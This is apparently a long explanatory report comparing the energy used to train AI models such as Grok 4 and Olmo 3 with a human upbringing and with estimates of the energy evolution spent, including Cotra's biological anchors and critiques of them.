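When two parents have two children, there is one parent's upbringing to count for each child, so f equals one and the formula has no finite answer. The sum runs back through all the child's ancestors, whose energy is a separate calculation. Assigning each person's energy to that person alone avoids this problem. The figure of 81 MWh per American does this by dividing the national total equally, without double-counting anyone's house or car. Adding a pupil's share of the teacher's 81 MWh, which would come to 70 MWh over 13 years, would count that energy twice.

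Food can also be counted twice, though the amounts are smaller. The extra 505 kcal a day that the Global Health eLearning Center recommends for a breastfeeding mother mostly ends up in the baby, whose own needs are already included in the 17 MWh. Only the extra food during pregnancy, about 0.1 MWh, adds to the total. Lee and Boe find that adults in foraging societies produce more food than they eat until at least age 65, and pass the surplus to children and grandchildren. Adding that surplus to the food the children eat would count the same calories twice.

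### Fuel and electricity

Grok 4's 310 GWh is electricity, while the 81 MWh per American is primary energy, which is energy as found in fuel before power stations turn part of it into electricity and lose the rest as heat. Dividing one by the other mixes two kinds of energy and makes the training run look smaller than it was. The correction is:

primary energy = electricity ÷ efficiency of the power station

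Epoch AI reports that xAI's data center appears to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines while it trained Grok 4. Turbines of that size turn roughly 35% of the gas's energy into electricity. At that efficiency, the run would have used about 890 GWh of gas, which equals about 550 American upbringings instead of 190. Large modern gas plants reach 55% or more, and at 55% the run would equal about 350 upbringings.

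Carbon emissions offer a cross-check because they depend on the fuel burned. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, and gives the average American's footprint as 14.3 tons a year, or 286 tons in 20 years. The ratio of about 540 is close to 550 partly by luck, since Americans also burn oil and coal, which emit more carbon per unit of energy than gas, and use nuclear and renewable power, which emit very little. But it suggests that 190 is too low for a comparison of fuel with fuel.

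The comparison with the brain's 3.5 MWh needs the same correction, because glucose is a fuel. Using 890 GWh of gas for the model raises the ratio from 88,000 to about 250,000. But a comparison that counts the gas used to generate electricity should also count the fuel used to produce food. If producing food takes ten units of fuel per unit of food energy, the brain's share of the diet takes about 35 MWh to produce, and the ratio falls to about 25,000.

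These corrections depend heavily on convention, as solar energy shows. If solar panels had powered the training run, many energy statistics would count each unit of electricity as one unit of primary energy, and the factor of almost three would disappear. Those statistics leave out the sunlight that grows food. Crops store about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, often less, so growing 17 MWh of food took at least 1.7 GWh of sunlight. Including it would roughly double the American total.

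### Which energy a decision changes

Altman argues for counting upbringing because a trained model and a trained person should be measured by the same rule. This has some merit, since the 310 GWh includes cooling and power conversion, which do no computation but keep the chips working, just as food, a house and a school keep a learner going. Including this support for the model while leaving out all of it for the person would be inconsistent.

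The opposing case is that energy figures matter mainly for decisions, so they should count only the energy use that a decision changes. Economists call this marginal accounting. A child eats whether or not anyone builds an AI model, and parents raise children for reasons other than getting questions answered. But a company that cancels a training run avoids using that electricity, unless it uses the chips for something else.

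Doctors in the United States are about 30 before they practice independently. If each additional doctor is assigned a full per-person share of national energy use for those 30 years, the total is 2.4 GWh. The 890 GWh of gas used to train Grok 4 would then cover the upbringing and education of about 365 doctors.

Suppose the decision is whether an 18-year-old should study medicine or take a job. That person will eat, heat a home and travel either way, but studying medicine also uses lecture halls, laboratories and a teaching hospital. If these take 10 MWh a year more than the alternative would, which is a generous guess, 12 years of training add 120 MWh, and the gas would cover the training of about 7,400 doctors. The extra watt used in concentrating adds only about 35 kWh over the 12 years. If the alternative was a job in an air-conditioned office, the difference in building energy could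 be almost zero. The whole 2.4 GWh would be relevant only to a decision about whether to have the child.

Marginal accounting treats the model the same way. All 310 GWh of electricity depend on the decision to start the training run, and a doctor's later question to the finished model does not change that amount. A health system that relied on a model and trained one fewer doctor would save up to 120 MWh in buildings. It would not save the 2.4 GWh, because the person who never became a doctor would still grow up and need food, a home and a way to get to work.

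## How much electricity training runs use

Epoch AI estimated the 310 GWh for Grok 4 from the number of chips xAI used, how long they ran and how much power such chips usually draw, whereas physiologists measured the brain's 20 W in living people. Most published figures for training energy are estimated in a similar way, but they differ in what they include.

### From chip-hours to gigawatt-hours

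Developers train large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do a great many multiplications at once. A GPU-hour is one such chip running for one hour. The standard formula for training energy is:

energy = GPU-hours × power per GPU × server overhead × PUE

Server overhead is the power used by equipment around the chips, such as ordinary processors, memory, fans and network switches. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the total power a data center draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and power conversion add 20% to the power used by the computing equipment.

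For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed that xAI used Nvidia's H100 chip and multiplied these inputs:

| Input | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 246 million | |
| Maximum power of one H100 | 700 W | 172 GWh |
| Average draw as a share of the maximum | 3/4 | 129 GWh |
| Overhead for other hardware | 2.03 | 262 GWh |
| PUE | 1.2 | 315 GWh |

Epoch AI puts the electricity used at 310 GWh. This works out to an average draw of nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, about as much as a small electric heater. The chip itself accounts for only two-fifths of that.

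### Which inputs are guesses

Of the five inputs, only the 700 W is a published specification. Epoch AI took the three-quarters figure from power readings during training. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-center operators, similarly guesses that AI training clusters run at closer to 70% than 100% utilization, although a chip's utilization is not the same as its power draw.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) provides better evidence. It reports the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and includes power readings taken from the H100 chips several times a second. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the chips drew 620 to 649 W, around 90% of their maximum. In reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices on problems with checkable answers,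 many chips spent time waiting for others, and the average for the larger reasoning model works out to about 490 W, or 70% of the maximum. xAI promoted Grok 4 as having had an unusual amount of reinforcement learning, so an average of three-quarters of maximum power is believable.

The combined overhead also matches a later Epoch AI estimate, though this is not an independent check because Epoch AI made both estimates. In a breakdown of AI data centers built around newer Nvidia systems, it put the overhead at 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for equipment outside the servers, and 1.4 for cooling and power losses at peak load. These multiply to 2.44, the same as 2.03 × 1.2. Morrison and colleagues used the 1.53 and 1.14 but a PUE of 1.2 from their data-center operator, for a total overhead of 2.09.

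The lowest of these values for power draw and overhead give about 250 GWh for Grok 4, and the highest give about 390 GWh. The number of GPU-hours is a bigger source of error. Epoch AI estimated it from what was known about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled that up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Epoch AI gives no range, but if the true number were half or double its estimate, the energy would be about 155 or 620 GWh.

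xAI's computing capacity provides a rough check on the 310 GWh estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that Colossus, the xAI data center in Memphis where Grok 4 was trained, needed 300 MW in March 2025. At that power, the whole site would use 310 GWh in 43 days. Grok 4 came out in July, so the 310 GWh estimate is feasible, but this check is too rough to distinguish it from 200 or 400 GWh.

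### Starting from operations instead

When a developer discloses the computation but not the chip-hours, an estimator has to work out how long the chips took, and this is the step where it is easiest to underestimate the energy. The round-number example of 28 GWh for a run of 10^26 FLOP was calculated for chips running close to their rated speed, but real chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

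*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips achieve 15 to 35% of their rated speed in pretraining and less in reinforcement learning. Its figures are for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. At those pretraining speeds, a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second would take 80 to 190 million chip-hours, or roughly 100 to 240 GWh using the Grok 4 power figures. Recent frontier runs require about 10^26 FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), so an estimate of 310 GWh for one of the largest is unsurprising.

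### Published figures side by side

The figures in the table come from different methods and include different energy uses, so the energy column alone doesn't reliably show which run used more.

| Model | Energy | Method | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1,287 MWh | Outside estimate | Servers and cooling |
| BLOOM (2022) | 433 MWh | Developers' GPU-hours × maximum power | Chips only |
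| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 21.6 GWh | Developer's GPU-hours × maximum power | Chips only |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3.6 GWh | Developer's GPU-hours × Epoch AI's factors for Grok 4 | Whole data center |
| Apertus 1.0 (2025) | about 5 GWh | Developers' module-hours × an assumed 560 W | Computing modules only |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 310 GWh | Outside estimate of GPU-hours × assumed factors | Whole data center |
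| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining (2025) | 1,423 MWh | Logged chip power × overhead factors | Whole data center |

Only the Olmo 3 figure starts from power logged during the run. The chips account for less than half of that figure, and the rest comes from multiplying by overhead factors.

The gap between the two oldest rows depends heavily on what each figure counts. GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open model from an international research collaboration, are almost the same size, at 175 and 176 billion parameters, but GPT-3's figure is three times as high. According to MIT, that figure comes from a 2021 paper by researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley. BLOOM's 433 MWh covers only the chips, calculated as 1.08 million chip-hours at 400 W. Adjusting it for average draw, servers and cooling, as in the Grok 4 estimate, would raise it to about 790 MWh and shrink the gap to a factor of 1.6.

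Emissions are even less useful for ranking runs by energy. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) lists 552 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for GPT-3 and 24.7 for BLOOM, a ratio of 22. Most of the difference comes from the electricity supply, since BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where most power is nuclear.

Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, and assumed that every chip drew its full 700 W throughout. This overstates the chips' electricity use, but Meta also left out servers and cooling, which understates the total by more. The same correction as for BLOOM gives about 39 GWh. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800-hours for DeepSeek-V3 but no energy figure, and says this count excludes earlier research and experiments.

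Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) estimates that pretraining the first version used roughly 5 GWh. The models were trained on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia Grace-Hopper modules, according to *Apertus* (2025). Each module combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, so the 560 W per module includes both but leaves out the network and cooling. The first version had models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Computation grows with the number of parameters, so the larger model would account for about nine-tenths of the energy even if the 5 GWh covers both.

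### Where GPT-4's 50 GWh comes from

The most widely repeated figure for a single training run is 50 GWh for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Masley's *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* quotes MIT Technology Review stating as fact that GPT-4's training used 50 GWh, enough to power San Francisco for three days.

Tor Björn Minde, a unit head at the Swedish research institute RISE, gives the arithmetic in a blog post from the time when GPT-4 was available only to paying users. He may not have been the first to publish the number. He starts from 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 100 days. Eight of them fit in a server that draws about 6.5 kW, so the calculation is:

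3,125 servers × 6.5 kW × 2,400 hours ≈ 49 GWh

Minde attributes the inputs to OpenAI, but OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the hardware or the amount of computation. In September 2025, USENIX, an association of computing professionals, published an article that describes the same inputs as leaked data, with a duration of 90 to 100 days. The article's lower figure, 43 GWh, is close to what 90 days would give.

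The calculation also assumes that each server constantly draws its maximum of 6.5 kW, which makes the estimate too high, and it leaves out cooling, which makes it too low. Correcting both errors with Epoch AI's factors gives 44 GWh.

Minde's computation and hardware figures are also inconsistent, which is another reason for caution. He multiplies 1.7 trillion parameters by 13 trillion tokens and by 6 FLOP for each combination, and gets about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. An A100 has a top speed of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 25,000 of them could do at most about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about half of what he says the run required. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 uses only some of its parameters for each token, which would make the FLOP figure too high without affecting the energy figure. At least one of the inputs must be wrong, and OpenAI has confirmed none of them, so the evidence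 supports only a rough estimate of tens of gigawatt-hours.

### A full account of one project

The table above covers only final runs or parts of them. Morrison and colleagues added up the energy for the whole Olmo 3 project. The project produced models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each in an instruction-following version and a reasoning version that works through a problem at length before it answers.

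The total was about 12.3 GWh. The final runs for all four models took 1.95 GWh of it, about a sixth. Experiments, failed runs and comparisons between possible recipes took about 8.3 GWh. The remaining 2.0 GWh went to running existing models to generate training data. (The paper gives these last two amounts as carbon emissions, which convert to energy at its rate of 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.)

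Morrison and colleagues report that development, meaning everything outside the final runs, took 82.2% of GPU-hours. This figure excludes data generation, which ran on a different supercomputer with AMD chips whose hours are not comparable. Measured by energy, the share is 80.9%. Including data generation raises it to 84%, which means the whole project used 6.3 times as much energy as its final runs.

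Development took a different share of the GPU-hours at each stage:

| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Further training on selected data | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Learning from example answers | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Learning from preferences between answers | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91 to 93% |

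Development takes the smallest share of computation in pretraining because a final pretraining run is too large to repeat often. The later stages need little enough computation that developers can run them repeatedly while adjusting the recipe. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, which concentrated on pretraining, found that development took about half of the computation. The researchers attribute the increase since then to the number of stages, each of which has its own settings to test.

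### What reasoning adds

The other much-quoted result is that post-training, which turns a general text predictor into a usable assistant, took 17 times as much energy for the reasoning version as for the instruction-following version. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the stages specific to the reasoning version used 98 MWh, compared with 5.7 MWh for those specific to the instruction-following version.

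Reinforcement learning explains most of the difference. In each round, one group of chips runs the current model to write answers, and another group adjusts the parameters according to which answers were right. The reasoning model's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, and writing them took 87% of the energy specific to the reasoning model. The chips that adjusted the parameters were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for answers.

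For the smaller model, the factor is less than 2 rather than 17: the reasoning version used 8.5 MWh against 4.6. Even 98 MWh is only 7% of the 1,423 MWh used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model, so at this scale reasoning adds little to the energy of the final run. It adds more in development. All the project's reinforcement learning, including experiments, took more GPU-hours than the two final pretraining runs.

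### Development energy at companies

Olmo 3 is small compared with frontier models, and a nonprofit institute developed it. Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs.

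To get the shares, Denain and Wu estimated the computation used to train each released model, converted it to dollars at an assumed chip speed and rental price, and divided the total by the company's spending. The results are sensitive to individual models. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its Hailuo video models, whose training computation is uncertain by a factor of ten.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of energy could be different. Denain and Wu point out that chips used for experiments are idle more often than chips in a final run. An idle chip costs as much to rent but draws less power, so final runs probably account for somewhat more of the energy than of the spending. The Olmo 3 records suggest that the difference is small, since development's share fell only from 82.2% to 80.9% when Morrison and colleagues counted energy instead of hours.

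The company figures also cover more than the development of one model, because they include research that helps only later models or none at all. Since xAI is not among the three companies either, applying the figures to Grok 4 is speculative. If Grok 4's final run accounted for 10 to 23% of the energy, the total would be about 1,300 to 3,100 GWh.

It is debatable whether that total should be compared with the energy a person uses to learn. Most of it goes to finding out which training recipe works, and a child does not have to discover how a brain should learn. If development energy has a human counterpart, it is the energy used over the course of evolution.

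### What developers publish

Developers of open models publish the most about the electricity used in training, though usually only for final runs. Morrison and colleagues reviewed earlier reports and found that Meta's Llama reports and the Olmo reports gave electricity use for final runs, while Google's report on its open Gemma models gave a single emissions figure for all pretraining.

Closed models are much harder to assess. Bahi and colleagues, who reviewed work published up to 2026, report that frontier developers have not disclosed the full computation, energy use or emissions of several recent models. Outsiders could estimate Grok 4's energy use because xAI had given some vague information about its chips. Documents filed for stock-market listings may reveal more than model reports have. Denain and Wu call these documents their best source so far, and expect more from OpenAI, Anthropic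 and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. Developers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but they need not publish it. The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation requirement unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. As a result, the regulator can ask for the energy figures of closed models, but the public gets figures mainly from developers of open models, many of whom have no legal duty to produce them.

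Morrison and colleagues suggest that a developer that does not want to itemize its experiments could publish a single multiplier, the energy used in development divided by the energy used in the final run. Unlike a full breakdown, this would reveal little about the methods the company had tried.

### How fast the power is growing

Any ratio between the energy used to train a frontier model and the energy used by a brain is out of date within a year or two, because training energy keeps growing and the brain's stays fixed. Epoch AI finds that the power needed for a frontier training run has grown 2.2-fold a year, with the largest runs now above 100 MW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the record holder in January 2019, needed 13 MW, and Colossus needed 300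 MW six years later.

Training time for frontier language models has also grown, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Together, the two trends imply that the energy used by a frontier run roughly triples every year. If Grok 4 was typical for its time, a comparable frontier run in mid-2026 would have used more than 900 GWh. This is an extrapolation, and no developer has published a figure to check it against.

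Training runs have been getting longer, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the trend to reach that limit around 2027. The power that runs draw could keep rising. Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

More efficient chips have slowed this growth but not stopped it. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in hardware efficiency at roughly 40% a year, well below the growth in computation. Developers also have little financial reason to save electricity. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. At its assumed price of $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5 to 13% of the total.

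### The basic ratio

The table below divides several of these totals by the 3.5 MWh that a brain uses in 20 years.

| What counts for the model | Energy | Multiple of one brain to age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 1.42 GWh | about 400 |
| Olmo 3, all development and final runs | 12.3 GWh | about 3,500 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with servers and cooling | 39 GWh | about 11,000 |
| Grok 4 | 310 GWh | about 90,000 |
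| Grok 4, if final runs are 10 to 23% of the total | 1,300 to 3,100 GWh | 400,000 to 900,000 |

The GPU-hours for Grok 4 are uncertain by a factor of two, so its usual ratio of 90,000 could be anywhere from 45,000 to 180,000. The Olmo 3 ratio of about 400 is based on much better data, because the developers logged the power their own chips used, but Olmo 3 is a far less capable model.

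## How much energy evolution spent

AI developers use development energy to find out how a model should learn. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection produced the human brain's way of learning. Estimates of the energy this took range from the energy used by the brains of everyone who ever lived to all the sunlight that reached the Earth in a billion years, which is about two trillion times as much. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 310 GWh, or 1.1 × 10^15 joules, so a frontier training run uses about 10^15 J.

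### Everyone who ever lived

The narrowest count takes the 100 billion people Altman mentioned and gives each of them a brain that uses 20 W for 30 years:

10^11 people × 20 W × 30 years ≈ 530,000 TWh ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 J

All the human brains in history have used about as much energy as the world now uses in three years, at roughly 180,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of primary energy a year. One TWh is a thousand gigawatt-hours. The brains' total is 1.7 million times the estimate for Grok 4's training.

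The inputs are all round numbers. Demographers' estimates of about 100 billion people ever born rely on guessed birth rates for long periods that left no records. Thirty years is a plausible average lifespan because a large share of children died young, and 20 W is the power use of an adult brain. Counting the whole body's 100 W instead would multiply the total by five. Changing any one of these inputs could shift the result by at most about a factor of ten.

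The sum is a poor measure of the energy evolution spent, though. By the usual reconstructions, more than nine in ten of these births came after farming began, long after the human brain reached its modern size. Most of these people passed on knowledge, such as how to grow crops, write or do science, by teaching it.

### Every nervous system since the first

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known attempt to include the animals. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took several reference points from biology. Her evolution anchor is the computation that all animal nervous systems did from the first neurons to modern humans. (Her lifetime anchor, which covers one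 brain growing up, is 10^17 times smaller.) The calculation is:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The time comes from a database of evolutionary splits, which puts the origin of animals at about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds down.

For the number of animals, Cotra uses the number of nematodes, which are tiny worms, alive today. Estimates range from 10^20 to 10^22, and she takes the middle. She leaves out larger animals because they would hardly change the total. Seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each would perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, a little less than the 10^25 she gets for the worms. Humans were also rare for almost all of the period, whereas tiny animals were probably about as numerous as they are now.

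The estimate of computation per animal is based on one well-studied worm, *C. elegans*, which has about 7,500 synapses. If each synapse carries about one signal per second, and each signal counts as about one FLOP, the worm does roughly 10^4 FLOP per second.

Converting the total to joules requires an estimate of efficiency. A human brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 W does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. If a worm's neurons are as efficient, 10^41 FLOP would have taken 2 × 10^27 J, the energy of about 2 trillion training runs. Over the whole period, that is an average power of about 100 gigawatts, which is modest for all the nervous systems on a planet.

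The gap is wider in FLOP than in energy. A frontier run of 10^26 FLOP is 10^15 times smaller than the anchor. The FLOP ratio is about 500 times the energy ratio because, on these assumptions, a brain does about 500 times as many operations per joule as a data center. That factor is very uncertain. The report behind Cotra's brain figure concluded that the brain does between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten.

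Shulman and Bostrom made a similar count based on insects in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), eight years before Cotra. They assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, then added a factor of ten for other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. They estimated that simulating a billion years of those neurons in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. Over a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, that comes to 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The low end appears to be an error, because their least demanding neuron model needs about 1 FLOP per second per neuron, which gives 10^34 FLOP per second rather than 10^31. With that correction, the range starts at 3 × 10^41 FLOP, just above Cotra's figure.

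### Starting from sunlight

Counting neurons requires guesses about animals nobody has counted. The researcher Ege Erdil avoided them by treating the whole Earth as a computer with a known energy supply. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe his method. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 J from the Sun each year. A law of physics, Landauer's principle, sets a minimum for the heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information:

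minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.4 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. Erdil started with 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, where the minimum is 3 × 10^−23 J. Dividing the year's sunlight by that gives about 10^47 bit erasures a year. He then reduced the number in four steps:

| Reason for the reduction | Divide by |
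|---|---|
| One FLOP takes many bit erasures | 100 to 1,000 |
| Real systems use far more than the minimum energy | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Most of the Earth's energy plays no part in evolution | 100 to 1,000 |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin | 100 |

Erdil estimated 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The reductions allow anything from 10^43 to 10^46. His estimate is 10,000 times Cotra's, partly because it covers everything in the living world that might count as processing information, not only nerve cells.

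A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 J, or the energy of 4 × 10^18 training runs. Plants and algae today capture roughly a thousandth of the sunlight, so the largest reduction in the third row of the table leaves 4 × 10^30 J, about the amount of energy that passes through living things.

Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt thought the minimum from physics was the wrong starting point, since nothing on Earth computes that efficiently. They proposed using the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body instead. They argued that either should give an upper bound because about half of sunlight reflects back into space or heats the atmosphere, so a joule of it does less computing on average than a joule in a person. Their upper bounds are 6 × 10^40 FLOP at the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 at the body's, both a little below Cotra's estimate.

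Ahuja and Schmidt's figures do not follow from their method. Multiplying 4 × 10^33 J by the brain's 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, over 3 million times their upper bound. At the brain's efficiency, five months of sunlight would supply their best guess of 9 × 10^37 FLOP. The most likely explanation is that somewhere in the calculation, the energy total covers about one year instead of a billion. An upper bound below Cotra's figure would also be odd, because almost all the energy that fed the nematodes in her estimate came from the Sun. Ahuja and Schmidt posted their work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked.

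The calculation supports Erdil when it covers the full billion years. The brain's 2 × 10^−14 J per FLOP is about 7 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit at 300 kelvin, which is within the factor of 1 million to 100 million that his first two reductions together allow. Applying his third reduction to the 2 × 10^47 FLOP gives 10^44 to 10^45 FLOP.

The answer still depends on what counts as computation. The Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico, compares the biosphere's rate of computation with the energy in sunlight and concludes that the biosphere computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than current supercomputers. Erdil's total implies about 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule of sunlight, only two or three times what a frontier training run gets from a joule of electricity. His total could therefore be too low if chemical processes inside cells count in full.

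The table puts the estimates side by side. For the row on people it assumes 10^15 FLOP per second per brain.

| What counts | Computation | Energy | Multiple of a 10^15 J training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains of all people who ever lived | 10^35 FLOP | 2 × 10^21 J | 2 million |
| All nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 J | 2 trillion |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, as published | 2 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP | 1 to 2 × 10^27 J | 1 to 2 trillion |
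| Share of sunlight used by evolution (Erdil) | 10^45 FLOP | 4 × 10^30 to 4 × 10^31 J | 4 to 40 quadrillion |
| All sunlight for a billion years, at the brain's efficiency | 2 × 10^47 FLOP | 4 × 10^33 J | 4 quintillion |

### The missing environment

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Nuño Sempere objects that neurons need an environment to react to. A program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player, and rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' world. Sempere does not know how detailed that world would have to be. His examples range from the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, to a planet with a realistic atmosphere, which might be far beyond current supercomputers.

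Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computation simulating the environment would add. Running the hardware for Minecraft or for an existing atmospheric simulation over the whole period would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, at most a few trillionths of Cotra's total. But that covers only one world at a coarse resolution. Running a separate Minecraft simulation for each of the 10^21 worms would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, 50 million times Cotra's total. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom, which would take 10^60 FLOP even at 1 FLOP per atom per second.

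Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, adds that a rerun of evolution would need simulated bodies to connect brains to their surroundings, and a way to generate the enormous variety of brain designs that evolution selected from. She expects simulating the environment to take a significant share of the computation but gives no figure. She also doubts that building the environment would delay progress, given how good virtual worlds already are.

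All of this raises the estimate of the FLOP needed to imitate evolution on computers by an unknown amount, but it does not change the energy that evolution used. Nobody had to compute the weather or the ground for real animals. Most of the energy that drove their surroundings came from the Sun, so the last row of the table already includes it.

### A search with no goal

Other objections imply that far less computation would be enough. Natural selection favors traits that lead to more offspring, and intelligence is only one of them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain also has drawbacks, such as higher energy use and slower growth, and that in a very dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from learning. Much selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the continuing contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been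 lethal also keep recurring, and selection has to remove them again each time.

An engineer evolving software could avoid much of this waste. Cotra gives two examples. Worm populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, because their size depends on how many worms the soil can feed. An animal's survival also depends heavily on luck, whereas an engineer could test directly for the ability in question. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that such savings could cut the computation by 5, 10 or even 25 powers of ten, but admit that they have no good basis for choosing among these.

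AI systems already show that learning can take much less computation than evolution used. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted by Ahuja and Schmidt. In Cotra's estimate, ancestral worms did that much computation every two seconds. GPT-4 is far more capable than two seconds of evolution could make an animal, so capability must depend on more than the amount of computation.

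Cotra used the anchor cautiously for this reason. She thought there was about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, but gave only 10% weight to the view that training would take close to the evolutionary total. She chose not to lower the anchor itself, partly because she may also have undercounted. Her count leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and simulating the DNA of the simplest animals might take more computation than simulating their nerves. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, thinks evolutionary search is so inefficient that the anchor deserves a weight of 3%.

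### Planets where intelligence never evolved

The estimates so far cover only Earth, where evolution did produce human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom ask how much that success can tell us about how likely such intelligence is to evolve. Whether it eventually evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every civilization will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, because the planets where it failed have no one to observe them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes produce observers.

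It bears directly on the energy estimate. If evolution succeeds on only a fraction p of planets, the average energy needed for one success is:

energy per success = energy per planet ÷ p

If p is one in a million, every figure in the table except the row on people would have to be a million times higher. Erdil estimated that the effect could multiply Cotra's anchor by as much as a million, to 10^47 FLOP, or leave it unchanged.

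Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. God creates ten people if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room, and one of them learns she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from everyone who exists. Being in one of the first ten rooms is certain after heads but has a 1% chance after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence is evidence for a world with more people, which cancels the first effect and makes the odds even.

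The self-indication assumption removes the problem for evolution. A universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains far more observers like us, so the assumption makes it 10^1000 times as likely as one in which intelligence evolves on almost no planet. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to settling a question of biology almost without evidence. The assumption would also make it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided this initially had any chance of being true.

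Under the self-sampling assumption, we have to answer the question from the biological record. An ability that evolved more than once is still evidence despite the selection effect, because human existence required it to evolve only in our own line. The last ancestor that humans share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use separately, and so have crows and elephants. So the evolution of fairly clever animals from ones with primitive nervous systems was probably not a one-in-a-trillion accident. This evidence does not cover human-level intelligence, which evolved only once, or the first neurons, which all these animals inherited.

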